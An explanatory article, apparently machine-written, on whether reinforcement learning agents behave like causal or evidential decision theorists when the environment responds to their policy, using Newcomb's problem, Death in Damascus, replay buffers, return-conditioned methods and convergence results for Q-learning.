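# Do reinforcement learning agents act as causal or evidential decision theorists when the environment responds to their policy?

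## Newcomb's problem as a learning environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Causal and evidential decision theory are two philosophical accounts of rational choice under uncertainty. Both rank actions by expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, but they use different probabilities. A causal decision theorist considers only what an action would cause, while an evidential decision theorist also considers what the action is evidence of. The two theories recommend the same action in most decisions, but they can disagree when someone or something has predicted what the agent will do and has already acted on the prediction.

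The standard theory of reinforcement learning does not account for such predictions. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that it assumes the environment responds only to the agent's actions, not to its policy. Other drivers, users of a recommendation system and other AI agents break that assumption because they form expectations about the agent and act on them. Although nobody built causal or evidential decision theory into the learning algorithm, its behaviour may resemble one or the other, depending on details of the algorithm and the predictor. These details are easiest to see in a small numerical example.

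### Policies, exploration and Q-values

At each step the agent takes an action in its current state, collects a reward and moves to the next state. In the standard model, the Markov decision process, the reward and the next state depend on the current state, the action and chance. The agent's policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that it takes action a in state s. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, and other policies randomise. The optimal policy earns the highest expected total reward, with later rewards discounted.

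An agent that doesn't know at first what its actions earn has to estimate it. Many algorithms do this with Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total reward from taking that action there and following the policy afterwards. A value-based learner usually takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value. It also has to explore by sometimes taking other actions, because an action that did badly once through bad luck might otherwise never be tried again. A policy-gradient learner adjusts the policy directly, by raising the probability of each action it tries in proportion to the reward that followed.

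### Two boxes and two recommendations

The physicist William Newcomb devised his problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows all of this except what the opaque box contains.

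An evidential decision theorist takes one box. In an example from the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, an agent is 95% confident of finding the million after one-boxing and 5% confident of finding it after two-boxing. The expected payoff is therefore 950,000 for one-boxing and 51,000 for two-boxing.

A causal decision theorist takes both boxes. The predictor has already acted, so the agent's choice can't change what is in the opaque box, and both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, whatever it contains. In a thought experiment from the same chapter, a friend has looked inside the opaque box and wants the agent to leave with as much money as possible. The friend would signal "take both" whether the box was full or empty, so the agent can follow that advice without waiting for the signal.

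Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the difference between evidential and causal decision theory in the notation of causal inference. The evidential theorist maximises E(U | A = a), the average utility among the cases in which the agent takes action a. The causal theorist maximises E(U(a)), the average utility if an outside intervention set the action to a without changing anything upstream of it.

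Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or two. One-boxers argue that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million. Two-boxers reply that the people who left with a thousand could never have won the million. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) counts 57 years of debate without a consensus. He argues for taking two boxes when the predictor is good but imperfect, and one box when it is so accurate that it must be simulating the agent's thoughts, because the agent then cannot tell whether it is the simulation. What a learning algorithm does in the problem can be studied through proof and experiment without resolving this debate.

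### Letting the environment depend on the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) turns Newcomb's problem into something that a reinforcement learning algorithm can play. Its model, the Newcomblike decision process, keeps the states, actions and discount factor of a Markov decision process, but makes transitions and rewards depend on the agent's whole policy π as well as its action. The transition function becomes T(s, a, π) and the reward function becomes R(s, a, s′, π), where s′ is the next state. Two agents can therefore take the same action in the same state and receive different rewards because one of them was more likely to take it. "Predictor" is a convenient name for whatever produces this dependence, whether or not it forecasts anything in the ordinary sense.

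R is defined even for actions that π never takes, so one can ask what a committed one-boxer would earn by taking both boxes just once. The model also lets the predictor's response depend on π in any way, whereas in game theory the other players give a best response to the agent's strategy. This flexibility suits human drivers, who work from a rough impression of how a type of car behaves and probably do not reason well about rare crashes. Bell and colleagues do mostly assume continuity, meaning that a small change in the policy makes only a small change in T and R. They argue that even a predictor with the agent's source code may be unable to read exact probabilities off it and may have to run the code many times and count the results, which produces forecasts that vary smoothly with the policy.

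Their realistic example is an autonomous car. Suppose its developers run a trial in which the car chooses at random each day between careful and more aggressive driving, and other people on the road cannot tell which it has chosen. Careful days presumably bring fewer accidents but somewhat longer trips, so the developers settle on careful driving and deploy the car widely. Other drivers then learn that this type of car rarely takes a risk, so they cut it off and refuse it right of way. Its trips take much longer than the trial suggested, and some of the safety gain disappears, because the trial measured careful driving among people who did not expect it.

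Some evidence suggests that drivers do respond like this. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites a field experiment in which Soni and colleagues found that people accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely around an autonomous vehicle. The experimenters attributed this to people exploiting its defensive policy. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* adds an anecdote from a driver who goes ahead of Waymo's robotaxis even when it is not her turn, because she is sure they will stop. Waymo has since changed how its cars drive, but this is not strong evidence that drivers were exploiting them. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) quoted a Waymo director who said the company was trying to make the cars "confidently assertive" because overly passive cars disrupt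 traffic. Passive cars would do that even if nobody took advantage of them.

A driver who takes a gap from a robotaxi makes the environment policy-dependent if they pull out before the car has done anything, relying on what cars of that type usually do. A driver who pulls out after seeing the car brake is responding to an action, which an ordinary Markov decision process covers.

### The problem in numbers

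Bell and colleagues reduce Newcomb's problem to a single state with small payoffs. The agent's policy one-boxes with probability p. The predictor sees the policy, but not the action the agent will draw from it, and forecasts one-boxing with probability p. The opaque box holds 10 if the predictor forecasts one-boxing and nothing otherwise. The transparent box always holds 5.

One-boxing then earns 10 with probability p, which is 10p on average. Two-boxing earns 15 with probability p and 5 with probability 1 − p, which averages 10p + 5. So two-boxing is 5 better whatever the policy. The policy as a whole earns the average of the two, weighted by how often it takes each:

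p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

That sum is highest at p = 1.

| Probability of one-boxing (p) | One-boxing earns | Two-boxing earns | The policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

For the car, two-boxing corresponds to giving way and one-boxing to holding its ground. Giving way is better in each encounter, whatever the other driver expects, but the car loses more from a reputation for giving way than it gains by giving way in the individual encounters.

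In every state of a Markov decision process, an optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q-value under that policy. Much of reinforcement learning relies on this rule, but it fails in the bottom row, where the optimal policy takes an action with a Q-value of 10 although another has a Q-value of 15.

The conflict persists with a less accurate predictor, as long as its accuracy stays above a threshold. Aryal and colleagues use a parallel version with 10 in the opaque box and 1 in the transparent one. Their predictor has accuracy α and forecasts one-boxing with probability (2α − 1)p + (1 − α), where p is the policy's probability of one-boxing. At α = 1 the forecast probability equals p, and at α = 0.5 it is 0.5 whatever the policy. One-boxing is the best policy in their version when α is above 0.55. If the transparent box held 5, the threshold would be 0.75. At every level of accuracy,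 if the policy is held fixed, two-boxing still earns the value of the transparent box on top of what one-boxing earns.

It matters a great deal that the predictor reads the policy rather than the action. In most philosophical versions, it forecasts the action itself with some accuracy α, and the agent cannot randomise in a way the predictor fails to anticipate. Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent such a problem. With the payoffs above, one-boxing would then earn 10α on average and two-boxing 15 − 10α, regardless of the policy. A learner that simply averaged its rewards for each action would find one-boxing better whenever α exceeded 0.75, so the problem would pose no puzzle about learning. Bell and colleagues think their own version is more realistic for AI systems, which can draw pseudo-random numbers while their source code reveals the probabilities.

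### Causal value, evidential value and policy value

The causal value of an action is its expected reward if the policy that the predictor sees stays fixed. In the numerical version, this value is 10p for one-boxing and 10p + 5 for two-boxing. Because the problem has only one state and one step, these are also the true Q-values.

The policy value is the expected reward of following a policy in the environment that the policy brings about, which here is 5 + 5p. It is defined for policies, not for individual actions.

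The evidential value of an action is the expected reward given that the agent takes it, taking into account what we can infer from the action about the prediction. How much we can infer depends on what we already knew about p. Suppose the agent will follow one of the two deterministic policies, but no one knows which. If it takes one box, p must be 1 and the expected reward is 10; if it takes both, p must be 0 and the expected reward is 5. In this setting, the evidential values of the two actions equal the policy values of the corresponding policies.

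Evidential values and the policy value can favour different choices once policies can randomise. Suppose half of a population of agents one-box with probability p = 0.9 and the other half with p = 0.1. An agent seen to one-box probably belongs to the first half, and the average p is 0.82 among one-boxers and 0.18 among two-boxers. The evidential values are then 8.2 for one-boxing and 6.8 for two-boxing. If p is instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the averages are 2/3 and 1/3, and the evidential values become about 6.7 and 8.3. Two-boxing then has the higher evidential value, even though the policy value rises until p = 1. If p is known exactly, the action gives no further evidence about p, so the evidential values equal the causal ones.

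Philosophers call this last case the tickle defence of evidential decision theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Ellery Eells argued that an agent which knows its own beliefs and desires already knows the common cause of its choice and of the prediction. It therefore learns nothing new about the prediction from its choice, and even an evidential theorist takes both boxes. Critics doubt that real agents know themselves so well. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, defends a modest version in which the right process of deliberation breaks the link between act and prediction. The encyclopedia entry adds that causal and evidential theories can still disagree if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does, a limit directly relevant to learning programs.

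Evidential value and policy value also differ when the best policy is a mixture. In Death in Damascus, a problem from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, a man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, who can predict his policy, has already chosen a city. In Bell and colleagues' version, the man gets 10 for avoiding Death and 0 for meeting him. Going to either city for certain earns 0, so the two deterministic choices have the same evidential value. Choosing by a fair coin toss earns 5 on average, the highest policy value available.

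### Ratifiable policies

Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability into decision theory to handle choices that are themselves evidence about their outcomes. A decision is ratifiable if the act still looks best once the agent has decided to perform it. Bell and colleagues extend the idea to policies. They call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes with positive probability has the highest causal value, given that the agent follows that policy.

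In the numerical Newcomb problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes (p = 0). Any policy with p above 0 sometimes takes one box when taking both would have earned 5 more. Yet p = 0 has the lowest policy value. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is the fair coin, which is also optimal, so ratifiable policies are not always bad. Ratifiability matters for learning because a value-based learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy if its estimates become accurate and it ends up choosing by them, as Bell and colleagues prove.

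They also define a weaker condition for learners that stop exploring. A policy is weakly ratifiable if all the actions it takes have equal causal value, whatever untried actions would earn. Every deterministic policy, including pure one-boxing, trivially meets this condition.

### What it means for a learner to follow a decision theory

A learning algorithm consists of a way to pick actions and a rule for updating after each reward. People who call it a causal or an evidential decision theorist may be referring to either of two facts about those parts.

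One way to classify a learner is by the quantity that its updates increase. Suppose a learner one-boxes with probability p = 0.5, and one-boxing earns 5 while two-boxing earns 10. If its updates follow causal value, it shifts towards two-boxing, for example to p = 0.4. The predictor responds to the new policy, so one-boxing now earns 4 and two-boxing earns 9. The policy value has dropped from 7.5 to 7, even though the learner moved towards the action that earned more. Updates that followed policy value would have raised p instead.

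A learner can also be classified by where its behaviour settles. In Newcomb's problem, a learner that settles at p = 0 matches the causal recommendation, and one that settles at p = 1 matches the evidential one. This resting point is easier to observe than the updates but less informative. In Death in Damascus, the fair coin is both ratifiable and optimal, so a learner that reaches it could have been following either causal value or policy value. Some learners never settle. Even steady one-boxing in Newcomb's problem may occur only because the predictor has access to the action itself, or because the learner stopped exploring before it ever tried two boxes.

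A high policy value also doesn't make a learner evidential by itself. Sjölander complains that decision theorists often claim one theory outperforms another without saying what they measure, and the complaint applies here. An engineer who judges a learner by its average reward is measuring policy value, and a causal decision theorist can accept that measure for choosing a policy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists may grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor looks, while maintaining that one-boxing itself is irrational. Setting p in advance does cause the forecast, so a procedure that compares whole policies and keeps p = 1 chooses the policy a causal theorist would choose, even though its action in front of the boxes is the one an evidential theorist would take.

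## How the source of the data decides which value a learner estimates

The simplest value-based learner keeps a running average of the rewards that followed each action and prefers the action with the higher average. In the numerical Newcomb problem, these averages can equal the causal values, which favour two-boxing by 5, or the evidential values, which can favour one-boxing by as much as 5. The averaging procedure is the same in both cases, and what it estimates depends on what the predictor responds to and which policies produced the rewards.

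A short calculation from the payoffs (not a published result) covers every case. Let f₁ be the share of one-boxing rounds in which the predictor had forecast one-boxing, and f₂ the share of two-boxing rounds in which it had done so. One-boxing then averages 10f₁ and two-boxing averages 10f₂ + 5, so

estimated advantage of one-boxing = 10 × (f₁ − f₂) − 5

One-boxing looks better if the opaque box is full at least 50 percentage points more often when the agent one-boxes than when it two-boxes. With Nozick's original amounts, a difference of 0.1 percentage points would be enough.

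### Predictors that forecast the action

If the predictor forecasts the sampled action with a fixed accuracy α, then f₁ = α and f₂ = 1 − α. The advantage of one-boxing is then 20α − 15, so any competent learner will one-box when α exceeds 0.75, the threshold from the previous section, even if all its data come from a single fixed policy.

A predictor can forecast the actions of an agent that randomises only if it has access to a cause of the random draw, such as the seed of the agent's pseudo-random number generator. Such a predictor also anticipates exploratory actions, so exploration doesn't make the agent's action independent of the forecast. A causal decision theorist would hold the contents of the opaque box fixed and still take both boxes. A learner could reach the same conclusion if it recorded what the opaque box had held and compared only rounds with the same contents, because two-boxing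 earns 5 more in each group. A learner that averages the rewards for each action over all rounds estimates the evidential values instead.

*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) reports an early experiment on a problem of this kind. The agent is an underwater robot near two leaking oil wells. It decides whether to repair one of them while a human worker decides about the other. If the robot repairs its well, it loses 2,000 when the forecast is that the human will also repair and 4,000 when the forecast is that the human won't. If it leaves the leak alone, it loses 1,000 or 3,000 respectively. These are the payoffs of the numerical Newcomb problem multiplied by 200 and reduced by 4,000, with repairing in place of one-boxing. The experimenters set the accuracy of the forecast in advance and varied it between runs.

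The experiment compared two learners. One used SARSA, a standard algorithm that updates each Q-value from the reward just received and the estimated value of the next action. The other averaged its payoffs. Both chose at random 10% of the time and otherwise took the action with the highest estimate. In results averaged over 50 runs of 10,000 rounds, SARSA learned to repair when the accuracy was high and to leave the leak alone when it was low. Around 0.75, where both actions have the same expected payoff, it chose more or less at random. The averaging learner followed the expected-utility calculation even more closely.

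Meyer and colleagues concluded that unmodified reinforcement learning arrives at the maximum-expected-utility solution. That is true of their set-up, but the fixed accuracy made it almost inevitable. In a prisoner's dilemma version, learners that received only their own payoff learned not to repair, which corresponds to two-boxing, while learners that received the sum of both robots' payoffs learned to repair. The algorithm's decision theory was the same in both problems, but in the prisoner's dilemma the other robot's choice did not follow the learner's own.

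### Predictors that learn from past actions

A predictor may forecast an agent well from its past choices, even without access to its code or random seed. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box whenever the agent one-boxed in the previous round. One-boxing then lowers the current round's reward by 5 and raises the next round's by 10. If the agent discounts rewards by a factor γ per round, one-boxing gives a higher discounted return when 10γ > 5, or γ > 0.5. If the predictor takes k rounds to respond, the condition becomes 10γᵏ > 5, so an agent with γ = 0.9 would still one-box with a delay of up to six rounds.

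The action causes the later forecast, so even a causal decision theorist one-boxes if it gives future rewards enough weight. But the learner has to connect the later reward with the earlier action, for example by including its last action in the state. A learner that looks only at immediate rewards will miss the effect. Under a fixed policy that draws its action independently each round, f₁ and f₂ are equal, so two-boxing looks 5 better.

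These distinctions help with a disagreement about repeated Newcomb problems in the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, wrote that any reinforcement learning algorithm would converge to one-boxing if it played Newcomb's problem repeatedly, "simply because one-boxing gives it the money". She expected this even though reinforcement learning naively looks like causal decision theory, because its models treat actions as inputs with no causes of their own. The agent would come to believe that taking one box makes the money appear, whether or not physical causation works like that. Finnveden agreed about the behaviour but not the label, and said that learning without a model of the environment leads to the evidential policy in most or all situations.

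Kosoy later narrowed the claim. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, asked what would happen if the predictor were much slower than the agent. Kosoy answered that the agent would converge to one-boxing if the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, but to two-boxing if it only analyses the agent's source code. She added that an agent would find it hard to discover empirically that a predictor responds to the probability of a choice.

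Demski also objected that discounting could undo the result even with a predictor that learns. If encounters are far enough apart, an agent might two-box each time even though it would prefer to be predictably a one-boxer. Kosoy replied that an agent that cares so little about the future should two-box, and that by convergence she meant behavior as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Demski was not persuaded, partly because if everyone can foresee the final round, the agent has no incentive to one-box in it and, by backward induction, none in the earlier rounds.

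The narrower claim seems right when worked through methodically, but "any reinforcement learning algorithm" is too broad. A learner that never credits an action with its effect on later rounds can keep two-boxing against a predictor that learns.

### Predictors that read the policy

In the numerical Newcomb problem of Bell and colleagues, the predictor sees the probability p but not the action drawn. If one fixed policy produced all the data, the action is independent of the prediction, so f₁ = f₂ = p and two-boxing averages 5 more than one-boxing. These averages equal the causal values.

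With data from several policies, an action becomes evidence about which policy produced it, and therefore about the forecast. The size of the effect follows from another calculation that comes from no published source. Let m be the average of p across all rounds and Var(p) its variance. Policies with a high p contribute more than their share of the one-boxing rounds, so the average p in those rounds is m + Var(p)/m. In the two-boxing rounds it is m − Var(p)/(1 − m). These averages are f₁ and f₂. Subtracting one from the other gives Var(p)/(m(1 − m)), and therefore

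estimated advantage of one-boxing = −5 + 10 × Var(p) / (m(1 − m))

The denominator is the total variance of the action, with one-boxing coded as 1 and two-boxing as 0. The fraction is the share of this variance that comes from differences between policies, and the rest comes from the random draws within each policy. One-boxing looks better once this share exceeds one half.

| Policies in the data | Share of variation between policies | Estimated advantage of one-boxing |
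|---|---|---|
| One policy with p = 0.5 | 0 | −5 |
| p ranges evenly from 0 to 1 | 1/3 | −1.67 |
| Half have p = 0.9, half have p = 0.1 | 0.64 | +1.4 |
| Half always one-box, half always two-box | 1 | +5 |

In every row, half of the actions are one-boxing, and two-boxing is worth 5 more than one-boxing for any given policy. But a learner given only the actions and rewards would reach opposite conclusions about which action is better from the top and bottom rows.

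A less accurate predictor weakens the effect. For the noisy predictor of Aryal and colleagues, the between-policy share is multiplied by 2α − 1, so at an accuracy of α = 0.9 the share would need to exceed 62.5% for one-boxing to look better. Larger stakes strengthen the effect. With Nozick's amounts and a predictor that reads policies perfectly, one-boxing looks better once 0.1% of the variation lies between policies. A learner would then need data from very nearly a single policy to estimate the causal ranking correctly.

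In the autonomous car trial from the previous section, other drivers responded to the same mixture of styles throughout, so comparing careful days with aggressive days measured causal values. If we instead compared several makes of car, each with a reputation for its own style, most of the variation in style would be between policies, and the results might favour the more assertive cars. That comparison could be confounded, since the makes may operate in different cities or have different brakes.

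### Replay buffers and logged data

Learning agents often produce such mixtures themselves. Many store past experience in a replay buffer and train on samples from it. As the agent learns, its policy changes, so the buffer ends up holding data from several policies. Unless the learner records which policy produced each experience, it will treat the predictor's different responses to those policies as differences between actions.

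If a learner picks the action with the higher average reward in its buffer 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time, p is always either 0.9 (the one-boxing phase) or 0.1 (the two-boxing phase). By the formula, one-boxing has the higher average reward when between about 17% and 83% of the buffer comes from the one-boxing phase. If the whole buffer comes from that phase, two-boxing has the higher average (14 against 9), so the learner switches to two-boxing. Once about a sixth of the buffer comes from the two-boxing phase, the low rewards of those rounds have pulled down the average for two-boxing enough that the learner switches back.

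If the buffer is large enough for sampling noise not to matter, and old data drop out in order, the learner keeps cycling between the two phases and spends about 83% of its time in the one-boxing phase. Its average reward is about 8.8 per round, against 5.5 for staying in the two-boxing phase. But a learner that starts with only two-boxing-phase data never starts cycling, because rewards in that data average 1 for one-boxing and 6 for two-boxing, so it keeps two-boxing. The same program can therefore end up in either pattern, depending on its first few thousand rounds. The one-boxing pattern also depends on old data. If the learner discarded everything from before its latest change of policy, its estimates would return to the causal values.

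Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed log that the learner can't add to. Under the formula, whether the learned values are causal or evidential depends less on whether the learner collected the data itself than on how many policies the data come from and whether the predictor could tell them apart. A log only records which rewards went with which actions, but it still gives causal values when it comes from a single randomising policy and the predictor reads that policy. An online agent can try actions out, but it still learns evidential values when the predictor forecasts which action will be drawn.

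### Asking for a high return

Some offline methods don't compare averages. Instead, they train a model to predict which action came next in the log, given the state and the total reward that followed (the return). To use the model, an engineer specifies a high return, and the agent takes the action the model predicts. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, which uses the same kind of neural network as language models. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a much smaller network matches it on most of the standard locomotion tasks, which suggests that its performance comes from conditioning on the return rather than from the transformer.

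This is a fairly pure form of evidential reasoning, since it treats a good outcome as evidence of which action was taken. It can fail even without a predictor. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with two gambles and a safe action that always earns 1. One of the gambles sometimes earns 1 but loses 2.5 on average. If the log contains all three actions equally often, a third of the episodes that earned 1 come from that gamble. An agent conditioned on a return of 1 therefore takes that gamble a third of the time and earns −0.17 on average, however much data it has. In the paper's test on this task, the return-conditioned method scored −0.02 at best, while a strong value-based method reached the maximum of 1.

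In Newcomb's problem, the effect of asking for a given return depends on which policies produced the log. If they were all deterministic, the log contains only returns of 10 from one-boxing and 5 from two-boxing. Asking for 10 makes the agent one-box, the predictor reads this new policy, and the agent earns 10. If the policies randomised, the log also contains returns of 15, all from two-boxing with a full opaque box. Asking for 15 makes the agent always two-box, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty and the agent earns 5. Even asking for 0 would work better, because a return of 0 only ever followed one-boxing.

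An agent that copies the actions that earned 15 never earns 15 itself, because copying them changes the forecast. This is worse than copying a winning gambler, since someone who does that will still win occasionally.

Paster and colleagues prove that an agent can reliably reach a goal by this method only if knowing that the goal was reached adds no information about the random behaviour of the environment. Their remedy, ESPER, groups together trajectories that differ only in chance events and conditions the agent on a high average return instead. ESPER reached the maximum on the gambling task and did better than plain return conditioning on Connect Four and the puzzle game 2048. It probably wouldn't help the agent in Newcomb's problem, because the averages still describe the old policy. With a log from a single policy at p = 0.5, the average returns are 5 for one-boxing and 10 for two-boxing,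 so conditioning on the higher average still leads to two-boxing and a reward of 5.

A less ambitious request can have a different result. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) argues that imitating successful episodes improves a policy cautiously, provided that the definition of success matches the objective. When actions have little influence on success, the method is too cautious and barely changes the policy. Suppose success in Newcomb's problem means earning at least 10, which happens whenever the opaque box is full. With data from one policy, one-boxing and two-boxing succeed at the same rate, so imitation leaves p unchanged. With data from policies whose p ranges evenly from 0 to 1, two thirds of the successes come from one-boxing, so imitation raises the one-boxing rate from 1/2 to 2/3. Any variation in p between policies would raise the rate, because this definition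 of success ignores the extra 5 from two-boxing. For the same reason, the definition fits the objective poorly. If the new policy then supplied all the data, the next round of imitation would leave the rate at 2/3.

### Hidden common causes

So far, conditioning on the action has sometimes led the learner to the better policy. The standard warning against conditioning on the action comes from cases with a confounder, a hidden factor that influences both the action and the reward but doesn't respond to the agent's policy.

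*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices learns, correctly, that the opened box contains the prize. When the model has to choose without being told where the prize is, it picks a box at random. If it treats its own pick like one of the expert's, it becomes certain that it will win, although its chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The remedy is to treat the agent's own actions as interventions, which are not evidence about what came before them, and to learn only from their effects.

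Another simulation used a slot machine with five arms and an imperfect expert who picks the best arm 60% of the time. An imitator that conditioned on its own past choices tended to repeat them. In one 20-round run, it chose the same bad arm in every round from the third on and won only five times. An imitator that treated its choices as interventions kept exploring and found the best arm in the runs shown. There were only three runs of each kind, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement, but the mathematics behind it is straightforward. The same argument applies when an engineer asks a model for a target return. The engineer chose the target without knowing the hidden facts, but the model wrongly treats it as information about them.

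Ortega and colleagues note that confounding in logged data is a separate problem, because someone other than the learner took the misleading actions. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) illustrates it with a casino that has two slot machines. A gambler's preference between them depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines are blinking, and the casino pays least on the machine it expects the gambler to choose. Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time, but a state inspector who assigns gamblers to machines at random measures a win rate of 30%, the legal minimum.

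In a second version of the example, the two kinds of data even disagree about which machine is better:

| | Win rate among gamblers who chose it | Win rate under random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| First machine | 40% | 35% |
| Second machine | 15% | 37.5% |

Random assignment shows which machine pays better on average because a coin toss makes the choice independent of the hidden cause. A learner that explores at random gets the same benefit, provided the casino can't predict its random draws.

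Even so, Bareinboim and colleagues show that an agent can do better than relying on average rewards under random assignment. In the original casino, both machines pay 30% under random assignment, so standard algorithms do no better than guessing. The gambler's inclination, however, contains information about the hidden factors. The payout table implies that gamblers would win 45% of the time if they noticed which machine they were about to play and switched to the other. The proposed rule compares the expected reward of each action given the action the agent was inclined to take. In simulations of 1,000 rounds, a learner with this rule and access to the observed win rates had about 0.9 fewer wins than perfect play, compared with about 150 fewer for the standard version. An algorithm that treated the inclination as an extra input had about 11 fewer, so most of the gain came from using the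 inclination at all. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to problems with many states and concludes that a fully autonomous system can do worse by discarding a human's intended action.

The trick works because the casino responds to drink and flashing lights, not to the rule the gambler finally uses to decide. A predictor that reads the whole policy would also respond to the rule "do the opposite of my first inclination".

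A learner may not be able to tell from a log which of these situations it is in. Suppose one-boxers in the log always earned 10 and two-boxers always earned 5. A predictor that reads policies would produce this log from a population of deterministic agents. The same log would also come from a world in which half the sites always fill the opaque box, regardless of the agents, and the agents at those sites happen to one-box while those elsewhere two-box. If a new agent goes to a random site in that second world, it earns 5 on average by one-boxing and 10 by two-boxing. Facing the predictor, it earns 10 as a committed one-boxer and 5 as a committed two-boxer. More data of the same kind can't distinguish the two cases. Ortega and colleagues similarly conclude that demonstrations are not enough for imitation without assumptions about the possible confounders, and in 2021 they regarded the problem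 as open.

Misleading logs can also make an agent's later learning worse. *Combining Offline Causal Inference and Online Bandit Learning for Data Driven Decision* (2020) tested an online learner that started with estimates from logged data. These estimates reduced its losses when the log had little or no bias, but a learner that relied on its own trials did better when the estimates were misleading.

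Random exploration of actions does not distinguish the two worlds either. In both, an agent that keeps its policy fixed and randomises its draws will find that two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing. At the randomly assigned sites, the agent needs no other information to choose a policy. With the predictor, the 5 is still a correct estimate of the difference in causal values, but it is a poor guide to which policy to adopt. An experimenter would have to assign whole policies at random and give the predictor time to respond to each to tell the worlds apart. For the car, this would mean putting careful and assertive fleets on the roads of comparable cities for long enough that other drivers learn what to expect, instead of switching styles from day to day.

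## What Q-learning and its relatives settle on

A value-based learner that collects its own data keeps changing its policy, and in a policy-dependent environment each change alters the rewards for its actions, so its estimates are always somewhat out of date. Bell and colleagues asked whether Q-learning and the algorithms closest to it eventually settle on a policy, and if so, which one. They found that if a Q-learner settles on a policy, it is one that causal decision theory endorses. Some Q-learners never settle, however, and one of those can spend nearly all its time one-boxing.

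### The update and the action rules

Suppose a learner takes action a in state s, receives reward r and moves to state s′. Q-learning then revises its estimate for that action and leaves the others alone:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − η) × old Q(s, a) + η × (r + γ × highest Q-value in s′)

Here η is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The numerical Newcomb problem has one state and one step, so the term with γ drops out, and the estimate moves a fraction η of the way towards the latest reward. If η is 1/n on the nth trial of an action, the estimate is the average of all rewards from that action so far. If η is constant, older rewards gradually lose weight in the estimate.

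The learner also needs a rule for choosing actions. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and explores the others with probability ε. A softmax learner takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where β is the temperature. If two actions have estimates of 10 and 5, softmax picks the first 73% of the time at β = 5 and over 99% of the time at β = 1. Designers usually lower ε or β as learning goes on.

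With two actions and a fixed ε, an ε-greedy learner has only two policies. It chooses the first action with probability p = 1 − ε or p = ε, and jumps between the two when its value estimates for the actions cross. A softmax learner passes through the values in between, and this difference matters a lot in Newcomb's problem.

### Why a policy that settles must be ratifiable

In their main theorem, Bell and colleagues prove that any policy a learner converges to is ratifiable if the learner meets two conditions. First, it becomes greedy, so that the probability of taking an action with the highest estimated Q-value approaches 1. Second, if its policy converges, its estimates converge to the true Q-values under the limiting policy.

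To prove this by contradiction, suppose the limiting policy sometimes takes an action whose causal value is d below the best one. Because the estimates become accurate, the estimate for that action eventually stays at least d/2 below the highest. As the learner becomes greedy, the probability that it takes the action shrinks to zero, which contradicts the assumption. In the numerical Newcomb problem, the only remaining limit is p = 0, so the learner can't settle on one-boxing.

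Accuracy is less obvious than greed because the learner's data come from its earlier policies, not the limiting one. But when rewards vary continuously with the policy, they approach the limiting policy's rewards as the policy converges, and recent rewards eventually outweigh old ones. Bell and colleagues prove accuracy for Q-learning and two close relatives, SARSA and Expected SARSA, when the learner keeps a separate estimate for each state and action, tries every action infinitely often and lowers its learning rate at a suitable pace, such as 1/n. They have to assume accuracy for neural networks.

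A continuous environment always has at least one ratifiable policy, meaning one that is optimal when the predictor's response to it is held fixed. Fixing the response leaves an ordinary Markov decision process, and Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one policy is optimal in the process it produces. A discontinuous environment may have no ratifiable policy. In one version of Death in Damascus, Death always goes to the city the man is more likely to choose, and to Damascus if the odds are even. Every policy then gives the man at least a 50% chance of going to the city where Death is waiting, although the other city is better, so no policy is ratifiable.

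A problem can also have several ratifiable policies. In a coordination game from the paper, the agent plays against an opponent who draws from the agent's own policy. Each gets 2 if both pick a, 1 if both pick b and nothing if they differ. Always picking a and always picking b are both ratifiable, the latter because switching to a while the opponent still picks b would earn 0. A third ratifiable policy picks a with probability 1/3 and earns only 2/3 on average. The theorem allows a Q-learner to settle on always picking b, which earns half as much as always picking a.

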